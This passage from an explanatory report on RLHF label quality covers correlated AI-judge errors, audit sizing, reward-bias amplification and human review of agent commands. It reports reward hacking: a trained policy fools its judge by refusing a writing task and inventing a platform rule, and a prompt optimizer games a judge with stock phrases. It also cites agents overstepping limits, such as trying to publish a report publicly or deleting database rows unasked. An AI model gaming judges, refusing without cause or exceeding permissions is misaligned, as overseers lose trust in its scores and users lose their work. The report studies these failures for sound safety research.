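If two models each give the right answer an average probability of 80% on questions with four options, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. Observed agreement of 0.75 would then give a similarity of about 0.28. A similarity of zero would mean the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy.

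Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. They also had nine AI judges mark free-text answers from 39 models, and every judge gave higher marks to models similar to itself, even after controlling for accuracy. A large model from Alibaba's Qwen family passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions.

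Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority of 100 human labels as correct. The number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some of these items are ambiguous, so a few of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on a preference benchmark with clearer answers. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between four and six independent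 votes, so people's mistakes overlap less.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models and found that all of them failed the same 17 of 330 problems on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. That is 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No vote, router or cascade that picks one of these models' answers can be right on more than 94.8% of the problems. A few of the 17 may have faulty reference answers. Disagreement between the models could still alert a person to a failure, unless they all give the same wrong answer.

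Chen also tested four routers, which predict which of 15 models to trust on each question. On a mixture of fairly easy benchmarks, perfect choices would have added 4.4 points to the accuracy of the best single model. The best router achieved about 9% of that gain, a result indistinguishable from zero. As with people and AI judges in the multi-domain study, some models were right where others were wrong, but the router didn't reliably predict which to trust.

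### Pairing judges from different model families

Choosing judges from different developers seems an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much it helps when two judges have to accept or reject a claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

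p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims, both accept 4% of them when their errors are independent, 8.2% when the errors have a correlation of 0.26, and 9.8% at 0.36. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% gives 6.8%. Making judges more accurate can therefore reduce shared errors more than making their errors moderately less correlated.

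Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, mainly with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, partly because two families were each represented by a single, weaker model. Without those two families, it was 8.4% for both same-family and cross-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer should measure how often two particular judges accept the same false claims, rather than infer it from who made them.

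On average, disagreement exposed only about two-fifths of the more accurate probe's errors.

Contradictions can reveal some of the remaining errors without human labels. If both judges accept the claim that 61 is less than 72 and also the claim that 61 is greater than 72, they must both be wrong about one of the claims. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions accounted for 30 to 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the dataset. The check also requires pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, and many judgments don't come in that form.

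Ranking the claims that both judges accept may make better use of review time. Gorbett and colleagues sorted these claims by how close the less certain probe came to rejecting each one. Among the 10% that came closest, 23% were false, while the error rate among claims chosen at random was 10%. Reviewers who started with that group would find more than twice as many errors per hour, but most of the shared errors would still be outside it.

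### Auditing the confident verdicts

In the fact-checking study, escalation left 125 AI errors among the confident verdicts that no person saw, an error rate of 7.6%. If a second AI judge exposed two-fifths of them, about 75 would remain, and the error rate would fall to 4.6%.

Now suppose a better judge is wrong on only 1% of its confident verdicts. As with a cascade's threshold, n random audits give a 95% chance of finding at least one error once 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05, so

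n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

The developer needs 299 audits. The last column of the table gives the number needed if auditors notice only 70% of the errors they are shown.

| Error rate among confident verdicts | Audits needed, perfect auditors | Audits needed if auditors notice 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6% | 38 | 55 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 |

A law-firm lawyer's comparison costs $32, so 299 audits cost about $9,600. They would probably reveal that errors exist, but not how common those errors are. Measuring a 1% error rate to within half a percentage point, with a margin of two standard errors, takes about 1,580 audits. Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly reject 5% of correct verdicts, 299 audits at a 1% error rate will produce about 15 false alarms and three real errors, so someone has to check each rejection again.

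Ranking verdicts by how likely they are to be wrong can make errors easier to find. If ranking doubled the error rate among the audited verdicts from 1% to 2%, 149 audits would give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. But the lower-ranked verdicts would still need their own random sample.

Rare but serious cases call for planted tests as well as a random audit. On one of the deception datasets, the AI judge was wrong about 40% of the time while its confidence stayed high. If such cases made up one in a thousand items, these errors would affect 0.04% of all verdicts, and a random audit would need about 7,500 items for a 95% chance of including one. Six planted transcripts with known answers would give the same chance of exposing the weakness, since 0.6⁶ is below 0.05. The random sample is still necessary because planted cases can test only the kinds of deception that someone has thought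 of.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A developer could test whether escalation suits a particular AI judge on several thousand items drawn at random from real use, plus planted cases of deception. Two AI judges would give a verdict and a confidence level for every item. Ordinary reviewers would judge every item too, including those the AI judges were sure about, without seeing the AI verdicts. Experts with plenty of time would then provide reference labels for every item on which any verdicts differed and for a random sample of the rest.

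With these labels, the developer could calculate how many correctable errors each signal would have sent to people for the same number of reviewer hours. The comparison should include confidence, disagreement between the judges, task type, and random choice as a baseline. The developer would have to set all thresholds beforehand, using separate items.

The experiment would have to be large. It would need about 7.84 × c/g² items to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain at the usual 5% significance level, where c is the share of items on which routing changes whether the verdict is right and g is the net gain in accuracy. If c is 3%, detecting a gain of one point takes about 2,350 items and detecting a gain of 0.4 points takes about 14,700, compared with the 952 tested in the multi-domain study.

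If most of the errors people could correct are in the tenth of items where the AI is least confident, escalating those items will find them with little human review. In the multi-domain study, though, the 13% of items where the AI was least confident contained only about 22% of these errors. If real work is similar, escalation will miss most of them, and reviewers' time would be better spent on random audits, which at least measure the errors that remain.

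## What happens when a model is trained on cheap AI labels

Some wrong AI labels will reach the training data, however carefully a developer uses confidence scores and audits. The harm they do depends mainly on whether the errors share a consistent bias. Training can still produce a good policy when the judge gets one label in five wrong at random, but if the judge even slightly favors one feature, that feature can fill the policy's outputs.

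### Random flips and consistent tilts

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability p, and an AI judge shares their preferences but flips a share ε of its labels at random. The share of labels favouring A is

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

As long as ε, the share of labels the judge flips, is below 50%, A keeps its lead, but the lead shrinks. With a two-point lead in reward, people choose A 88% of the time. If the judge flips 20% of its labels, A wins 73% of them, which corresponds to a lead of about one point under the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model still ranks the two correctly, and the developer can compensate for much of the reduced lead by lowering the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

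Now suppose that responses with some feature, such as a confident tone, are no better than others, but the judge picks them 53% of the time instead of 50%. The reward model fits these labels by giving the feature a bonus of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12 points.

To see what training does with 0.12 points, let β be the weight on the Kullback–Leibler penalty (the τ of the standard method), π₀ the starting policy's probability for a response, and π the new policy's. For one prompt, training maximises

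sum of π × r − β × sum of π × ln(π/π₀)

where both sums run over all possible responses. They combine into

−β × sum of π × ln(π / (π₀ × exp(r/β)))

Dividing π₀ × exp(r/β) by its total, Z, makes it a probability distribution and changes the expression only by a constant. What remains is −β times the divergence between π and that distribution. It reaches its maximum, zero, when the two are equal, so the best policy is

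π = π₀ × exp(r/β) / Z

If a feature adds δ to the reward and nothing else differs, training therefore multiplies the odds that an output has the feature by exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.12 and β = 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of 3.3, so a feature that was in half of the outputs before training is in 77% of them afterward.

| How often the judge picks the feature | Bonus in the reward | Share of outputs, β = 0.5 | Share of outputs, β = 0.1 | Share of outputs, β = 0.05 |
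|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 53% | 0.12 | 56% | 77% | 92% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, the policy would show the feature exactly as often as the judge picks it, and at lower values it amplifies the judge's preference. By comparison, flipping 3% of labels at random would shrink a two-point lead by only a tenth. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so these figures indicate the direction and rough size of the effect.

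Amplification also makes a bias easier to find after training than before. Distinguishing a judge's rate of 53% from a human rate of 50%, with a margin of two standard errors, takes about 1,100 human labels. Noticing that a feature has gone from 50% to 77% of outputs takes about 14 outputs, provided someone thinks to count that feature.

### How many labels have to be wrong

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested random flips on real data by training reward models on HH-RLHF with the preferred and rejected responses swapped in up to 50% of pairs. The average reward gap between the two responses halved at 16% wrong labels for a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for one with 2 billion. These results roughly match the formula for random flips, which predicts that the gap halves at 25% for small leads and about 20% for a two-point lead.

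Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, hardly changed. It fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, and the smaller model still scored above 61% with 30% swapped. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore lose half of the reward signal without noticing. The reward model can also learn patterns other than quality. With half the labels swapped, the labels contained no information about quality, yet the correlation between reward and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

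Errors did far more damage when they were concentrated on close pairs. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. An AI judge probably makes most of its mistakes on close pairs, so a 30% error rate may be much worse than flipping 30% of labels at random.

Wu also tested best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. For each of 200 prompts, the corrupted reward models picked from up to 64 responses, and the uncorrupted reward model scored their picks. Selection helped less as Wu swapped more labels, and with 50% swapped it did no better than picking at random. But every corrupted model scored its own picks higher as N grew. Wu didn't train a policy in this experiment, and the "uncorrupted" model was trained on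 ordinary, noisy human labels.

### How a bias enters the reward

A reward model can learn a bias that the judge doesn't have. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model so that whenever a prompt contained "can you", it wrote good responses that mentioned "AI" and poor ones that didn't, about equally often. GPT-4.1 ranked four of the Qwen model's responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. Only the preferred response mentioned "AI" in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.1%. When people labelled the responses under the same protocol, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

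These labels were mostly right, because the responses with "AI" were better. The word itself wasn't the reason for GPT-4.1's choices, since it chose the response without "AI" 79% of the time when two responses had similar content. But a preference label doesn't record the reason for a choice. The reward model trained on these labels preferred the version with "AI" in 77% of such matched pairs, and scored it 0.61 points higher on average. At β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.61 would multiply the word's odds by about 450, enough to raise it from 19% of responses to 99%. In the experiment, both reinforcement learning and DPO raised it to nearly 100%.

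Best-of-N selection also amplified nine more worrying biases, including sexism, brand promotion and self-preservation. The researchers had built in the link between bias and quality, and they leave open whether ordinary training creates such links. Even when the biased responses were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 raised their share from 11% to 33%, though their share didn't rise when there was no link.

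More accurate labels wouldn't have prevented this. Four outside reward models with no preference for the word "AI" also selected responses containing it, because those were the better responses available. A developer would need good responses without the word and poor responses with it to separate its effect from that of quality, so the choice of responses to label can matter as much as the choice of judge.

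Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, may start with the human labels. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows theoretically that the reward for agreeing depends on the average log-odds that labellers choose agreement in pairs with one agreeing and one correcting response. These log-odds can favour one response even when labellers choose the other more often. Suppose labellers choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the user's mistake is dangerous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or −0.09, so the reward is slightly higher for correcting the user.

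Random flips can also do harm in this example. If the labellers flip 5% of their labels, the 60% becomes 59% and the 1% becomes 5.9%. The average log-odds rise to +0.05, so the reward now favours agreement. The log-odds for each pair keep their sign, but noise shrinks large log-odds more than small ones, so the firm verdicts on dangerous cases lose the most weight. Careful labels on serious cases may therefore be especially valuable, even if there are only a few.

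Shapira and colleagues measured the tilt on prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. As the theory predicts, increasing N in best-of-N selection produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the others.

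Shapira and colleagues see this as a reason to consider AI feedback based on explicit rules, which doesn't have to copy labellers' wish to be supportive. But AI judges can be compliant too. Wu told thirteen models that their earlier choice between two responses was wrong, or otherwise pressed them to change it, and the median model changed its choice 91% of the time.

AI judges may also favour models related to them. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how far judges favour student models trained on text from a model related to the judge. The bias score averaged 19.3% when the model that wrote the text was derived from the judge, 8.9% when both came from the same series of models, and 2.8% when they came from different series. These scores measure bias in evaluation, but if such a judge labelled training pairs that included a related model's responses, the reward model could learn to favour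 that family's style.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Overoptimization occurs when training against a flawed reward raises the reward while true quality falls. The formula for the best policy shows how this can happen after a period of real improvement. Suppose a model gives three kinds of response. At the start, half are ordinary, with a reward and a true quality of 0. Nearly all the rest are good, with 1 for both. One response in a thousand uses a trick that earns a reward of 2 but has a true quality of −3.

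| | Good responses | Trick responses | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 | 73% | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| β = 0.5 | 87% | 1.3% | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| β = 0.2 | 77% | 23% | 1.22 | 0.08 |
| β = 0.1 | 2% | 98% | 1.98 | −2.91 |

The reward rises with each row of the table, while true quality peaks and then collapses. A random audit of 1,000 responses before training would find about one example of the trick.

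Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton documented this pattern in 2022. They used one model as a stand-in for the true judge, trained reward models on its labels, and optimized against those reward models. The reward models' scores kept rising after the true judge's score had begun to fall.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with language models as judges. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b supplied reference scores from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate them. The largest judge that scored without reasoning reached 88 on an agreement scale where 100 is perfect. Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score from them, while the policies' reference scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither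 did a Kullback–Leibler penalty. Rubrics from gpt-oss-120b raised the judge's agreement to 90, but the policies still learned to exploit it.

Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring, and had learned from the reference judge's own reasoning, kept earning higher reference scores, but a Llama policy did so by tricking the judge. Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it refused, marked the end of its response, and added a note that the refusal was correct. It also made up a platform rule against writing essays. The policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples the researchers inspected. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, preferred the policy's creative writing to that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a public benchmark. Warning the reference judge about the trick in its instructions didn't help.

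Anyone reading a few of these outputs would have seen the problem, but two strong AI judges missed it. This weakens the evidence from experiments that use an AI judge to measure final win rates, including the test of Debiased DPO on summaries and dialogue.

An agent can exploit a judge even if the agent's weights never change. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on months of running optimizers that rewrite an agent's prompt and keep changes that raise its score. In a review task, the judge gave higher scores to explanations with certain stock phrases, and an optimizer made the agent put them in every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent identified defects no more precisely than before. In another run, a data error had marked a contract without required tax clauses as compliant. Because of this error, the optimizer deleted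 the correct tax rules from the agent's prompt.

Wahi also made four rounds of changes to the rubric of a code-quality judge, but the judge did not improve. Making the judge give its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. These are field observations from test sets of 9 to 100 cases, mostly from single runs.

### Removing one bias at a time

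A developer who discovers a bias can subtract a penalty for it from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this with the bias toward longer responses. They trained a small Llama model against one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models and subtracted a penalty for every token. At the largest penalty, the average response was 170 tokens long, compared with 204 without a penalty. But the model's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the drop.

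The same training without the length penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. A likely reason is that caveats add length, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway. Once longer answers no longer raised the score, confidence was the easiest way left to raise it.

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that testers can't reliably distinguish a real fix from a substitution using a fixed set of old responses, even if they know the true quality of every response. The same corrected reward can improve one starting policy and harm another, while every test on the old responses gives the same result. They then re-tested a published correction for length, which cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across a whole benchmark. But within individual prompts, the four strongest reward models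 now favoured shorter responses, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before.

A correction estimated from human labels on old outputs has the same weakness, whether the developer subtracts a known bias or uses Debiased DPO. The Llama policy that cited invented rules presumably did so rarely, if ever, before training. Human labels on its early responses could have shown how much length or confidence inflated the judge's scores, but not how highly the judge would score a trick the policy hadn't yet learned.

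Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward on the outputs it produces, through best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two different starting policies. The tests should track length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved elsewhere. Even a thorough test covers only the features someone has chosen to track.

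### Cleaning and reweighting the labels

A developer can also try to clean the labels before training. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four public datasets, using DPO to train a Llama model on each cleaned set. One method produced the highest average reward on all four datasets. It removed a pair of responses if most of six public reward models scored the rejected response above the chosen one. Flipping the labels of those pairs instead gave a lower reward than removal on every dataset, and a lower reward than no cleaning on three. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the average reward was 8.5 after removal, 6.3 without cleaning and 3.2 after flipping.

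When the committee is wrong about a pair, removing the pair loses a correct label, but flipping the label makes it false. RLTHF risks adding false labels in this way, because Xu and colleagues flip the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly. But another reward model did the final scoring in Yeh and Li's main test, so any preference it shared with the committee would have looked like an improvement.

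In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) keep every label but learn how much each should count. Their method gives every training pair a weight of 1 and trains a reward model. It then calculates how a small change to each weight would have changed the model's error on a small, trusted target set. It raises the weights that would reduce that error, lowers the others, and continues training with the new weights.

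Without learned weights, a reward model trained on 45,000 human labels was better than one trained on 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash, and training on both was no better than training on the human labels alone. The mixture did best when the weights were learned. The trusted set seems to add a way to tell which AI labels help.

The experiment also compared ways to divide a small supply of trusted labels. Driss and colleagues had up to 6,796 preference pairs in science, mathematics and coding. For every number of pairs they tested, they got the best results on new pairs by reserving 250 to set the weights and adding the rest to the training data. Using all the pairs for only one of these purposes gave worse results.

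The weights can be reused, so they don't have to be learned again for each model. Weights learned with a reward model of 0.5 billion parameters also improved reward models of up to 7 billion parameters, and a simple rule for predicting weights worked on new pairs. But Driss and colleagues didn't train a policy with any of these reward models. Also, the trusted set contains only existing responses, so it can't show which AI labels will mislead a policy that has learned to write something new.

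### Fresh labels on current outputs

New labels on the policy's current outputs could reveal a trick once the policy has started to use it. Hahm and colleagues tested this on their "AI" bias. After each round, they had the best policy so far answer 2,560 new prompts four times each, had GPT-4.1 rank the responses, and added the new pairs to the old ones. They then trained a new reward model and restarted training from the original policy.

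The bias grew as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. Its growth slowed in the fourth, and the new labels largely suppressed it only in the fifth, when the policy's quality also improved more slowly. By the end of a round, nearly every response mentioned "AI", so most new pairs had the word in both responses. A label on such a pair gives no information about whether the word is good or bad, and the new labels helped mainly by diluting the old ones.

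Fresh labels would probably work better if the developer also chose which responses people compare. Pairing a current response with one that lacks the suspicious feature tests that feature directly. For the policy with the invented rules, people would only have to compare its refusals with ordinary answers to the same prompts. Someone would have to notice the feature first, which is a reason to have people read a random sample of current outputs throughout training.

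The test used AI labels and the DeepMind experiment used a simulated labeller, so neither shows what fresh human labels would achieve. Fresh human labels would also bring back the delay.

### Human and AI labels at equal cost

Most comparisons of human and AI labels use the same number of each, so they leave out the main advantage of AI labels, which is their lower price. Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers and found that the two kinds of label gave similar results on summaries and helpful dialogue. Xu and colleagues also held the number fixed, and found that the choice of AI judge mattered. On summaries, replacing GPT-4o with the weaker GPT-4o mini lowered the policy's win rate by almost 3 points.

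Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human-labelled and AI-made data at equal cost instead, and knew of no earlier study that had done so. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the preferred responses and then with DPO. For the AI-made data, a small model wrote the prompts and responses, and a larger one voted 32 times on each pair. Each pair cost one cent for helpfulness and two for summaries, and nearly all of that went on the votes. The researchers put the cost of a human-labelled pair at $1.30, so for helpfulness $100 bought about 77 human-labelled pairs or 9,800 AI-made ones.

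At every budget up to $1,000, AI-made data did at least as well as human data on helpfulness, and most of the gain came from the first few hundred dollars. Spending more on AI-made data after that didn't help, and one model's win rate fell from 88% to 79% at $1,000. Models trained on human data improved more slowly but kept improving. At $13,000, the best human dataset beat the AI-made data's peak on helpfulness for two of the three models. On summaries, it didn't catch up for any of them, and Llama reached 59% with human data and 72% with AI-made data. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources generally did worse than using the better one alone.

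Judge bias could explain the early plateau, but so could the small model that wrote the responses. The two kinds of data differed in their prompts and responses as well as their labels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Training on one human dataset, which inferred preferences from votes on Reddit comments, made the models worse.

The win rates came from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of the judge that was fooled by the invented rules. Two of the researchers checked 50 of its verdicts on each task, and its verdicts matched theirs about as often as theirs matched each other's. That is reassuring about ordinary responses, but a sample this small could miss a rare trick that fools the model.

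Because the study used DPO, it also didn't compare reward models. No published experiment seems to compare reward models trained on human and AI labels for the same responses at equal cost, then train policies against both and have people judge the results.

### What a decisive test would need

In such an experiment, people would label as many pairs of responses from a shared pool as the budget allowed. An AI judge with the same budget would label those pairs and then as many more as it could. The shared pairs would allow a comparison of label quality, and the extra pairs would show how much it helps to get more labels for the same money.

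The researchers would train a reward model on each set of labels, then train policies against each reward model at several values of β, repeating runs to measure chance variation. They would save each policy at regular points. People with enough time, who couldn't see any AI verdicts, would compare the saved versions. For an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point departure from an even win rate, the researchers would need about 2,200 comparisons per pair of versions. These would cost about $1,500 at Lee and colleagues' figure of 67 cents each, though expert comparisons would cost far more.

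Researchers could train two more policies to test when to buy human labels. For the first, people would label only the starting policy's outputs, and researchers would use those labels to correct the AI judge throughout training. For the second, people would provide the same number of labels in batches during training, each on the current policy's outputs. If the first policy fell behind the second as β decreased, developers should spread their human labels across training. If a policy trained on AI labels alone performed as well as both, even at the lowest β, developers would do better to use human labels on that task to evaluate the finished model.

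## How reliable the human judgments are, and when they set the standard

A human label can cost a hundred times as much as an AI label. It is worth that price only if the person is right where the AI judge would have been wrong. Anthropic tested this on command approvals in Claude Code, where people did very badly.

### One dangerous command per tester

For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

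The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which an AI judge reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | AI judge blocked | AI judge allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the AI judge would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the AI judge caught alone. The testers did worse on the commands the AI judge missed, where they were most needed. They blocked only 5.2% of those, compared with 14.6% of the commands it caught. If their errors had been independent of the AI judge's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, rather than 6.

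Fatigue probably explains part of the testers' low blocking rate. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the AI judge's rate stayed flat. The agent in Alexander's experiment issued 50 commands in about six minutes.

The study has serious limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it made auto mode the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they may have been less careful than developers whose own projects were at risk. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either side, and a judge that blocked every command would have scored 100%. It also doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

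Even if developers were three times as alert on their own projects, they would still catch only about 41% of dangerous commands, less than half the share the AI judge caught. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that constant requests wear people out, but noted that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which limits the damage from an error whoever does the reviewing.

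### Commands and plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Attentive users would do the same if 97% of the requests were fine, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But many users choose to turn off some or all of the requests. By Anthropic's count, 62% have either used the mode that skips all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

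Manual approval was also associated with more harm in real use. Anthropic had a model regrade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent did something at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database without the user's explicit request, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

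When Claude presents a plan for approval, people reject it 39% of the time, 13 times the rate for single commands. A rejected plan isn't necessarily bad, because the user may have wanted something else, but the figure suggests that people read plans and have opinions about them. A plan is probably easier to judge than a shell command, and it arrives before the user has answered dozens of other requests.

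This is a reason to ask people for fewer and larger judgments. Instead of approving dozens of commands one by one, a person could spend that time reading one plan carefully. But a plan can't cover everything. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Someone who had approved a plan to upload the report would have had no warning that Claude might make it public. The AI judge stopped the attempt and asked the user what to do.

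Experienced users seem to be moving towards this kind of supervision. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks. Neither finding shows whether they interrupt at the right moments.

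### How often people contradict themselves

Whether a command is dangerous doesn't depend on who judges it, but two people can disagree about which response is better without either being wrong. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on earlier research to argue that labellers can disagree because of ambiguous wording or differing values as well as error, and that fitting a single reward to everyone's labels hides which of these caused the disagreement. If 60% of people firmly want one kind of answer and 40% firmly want another, the reward model learns the same modest lead for the first kind as if everyone slightly preferred it. With β at 0.1, training could then increase the majority's kind from half of all answers to 98%.

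Asking the same person twice measures consistency without the effect of differences between people. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. Only one response in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again and preferred the same response 68% of the time. This rose to 74% where they had first called one response much better and fell to 59% where they had called it slightly better.

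To see what this implies for a single label, suppose each person has a settled preference and reports it correctly with probability c. Two reports agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = c² + (1 − c)²

Agreement of 68% gives c = 0.8, so a label would match the person's settled preference 80% of the time. An AI judge that always predicted that preference correctly would still appear wrong on one label in five. The estimate is rough, because the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 points and the formula counts a real change of mind as a mistake.

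Human inconsistency explains only part of the AI judge's disagreement with users in this experiment. On pairs where users had a strong preference, the judge agreed with them 59.6% of the time, even though it could see their personal information. The retest implies that c, the chance that a person's label matches their settled preference, is about 0.85 for those pairs. If the judge identifies settled preferences with accuracy a, it should match people's labels at a rate of ac + (1 − a)(1 − c), so a is about 64%. A small model trained on other users' choices matched 72.8% of the labels, so human labels contain information about preferences that the AI judge missed.

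Some labels may not record a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a person in the PRISM dataset who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They also examined PluriHarms, in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, although this covers only three pairs of prompts. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

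These inconsistencies didn't cancel out. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm, and dropping the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable labels make harm ratings too lenient. But the gap could also arise because someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent, since their ratings have little room to differ. The researchers leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

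Developers can't easily screen out such raters in advance, since neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted who would be inconsistent. To identify them, developers would have to show raters some items more than once. Public preference datasets rarely include repeats, so nobody can calculate c for most of them.

### When working conditions push labels one way

Collecting more labels will average out random mistakes, but not errors that many raters make in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that working conditions could cause such errors. They suggest that people under sustained strain, for example after hours of reading about abuse or self-harm, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis but no measurements. The evidence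 of strain comes mainly from content moderation, not preference labelling.

The possibility still matters because training can amplify a small shift in the labels. If a share f of the labels comes from people under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing one kind of response by δ, the overall preference moves by f × δ. With 20% of labels affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, a 50% preference becomes 53%. In the earlier calculation, training on a preference of that size at β = 0.1 raised a feature's frequency from 50% to 77% of outputs.

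Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks, just as correlated errors reduced nine AI judges to about two independent votes. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 labels, one from each rater, give about as much information as 48 independent labels. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference labellers. It affects only the noise in the labels, so the 3-point shift would remain even if every rater worked independently.

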